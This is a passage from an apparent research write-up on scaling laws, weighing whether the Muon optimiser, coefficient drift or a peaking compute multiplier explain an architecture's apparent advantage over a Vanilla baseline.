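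No single error explains the result, but several in the same direction could account for much of it. Random variation is much smaller than the result, since repeating one Vanilla run changed its loss by 0.0003 nats.

The optimiser is harder to rule out as a cause. All the main runs used Muon for most parameters. The team found that Muon's advantage over Adam was constant when they scaled width alone but shrank when depth grew too, so part of the operator's growing benefit might come from repairing a weakness of Muon in deep networks. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports that the fitted exponent changed with the optimiser in a simple regression problem, but leaves open whether this carries over to large language models. Repeating the Vanilla and Untied-Grow runs with Adam would show whether the operator's benefit still grows without Muon.

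### A coefficient that drifts

Over a finite range, a coefficient that changes slowly with scale looks the same as a different exponent. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* shows how easily a change in one can offset a change in the other. Separate Chinchilla-form fits for five optimisers gave parameter exponents from 0.34 to 0.49 and coefficients from 449 to 4,966. Refitting with one run left out moved the exponent and coefficient together along a curve that kept the size term A/N^α nearly constant. The paper recommends shared exponents, with one factor for each optimiser that rescales the parameter count and another that rescales the tokens. A shared-exponent fit of this kind would treat Untied-Grow's compute as equivalent to a larger amount of Vanilla compute, by a factor that rises from 1.30 to 1.55.

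Such a factor can also stop rising. In one variant of Operator-1, the team fixed the prelude at one layer and the coda at two and grew only the core. The multiplier rose to a peak and then declined. A fit that stopped at the peak would have given a steeper exponent. When all three stages grew in proportion, the multiplier was still rising at 10^20 operations, but the measurements cover only a factor of 100 in compute.

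The held-out model cannot show whether the rise continues. If the multiplier stayed at 1.55 instead of following the fitted exponents to about 1.74 at 1.2 × 10^21 operations, the gap between the two architectures' losses would change by only about 0.01 nats, a third of the forecast's error. Even at 10^25 operations, the gaps under the two possibilities differ by less than 0.02 nats, although they imply very different amounts of compute. A direct test needs Vanilla and Untied-Grow runs at the same budgets, each with several seeds, over at least another factor of 100 in compute.
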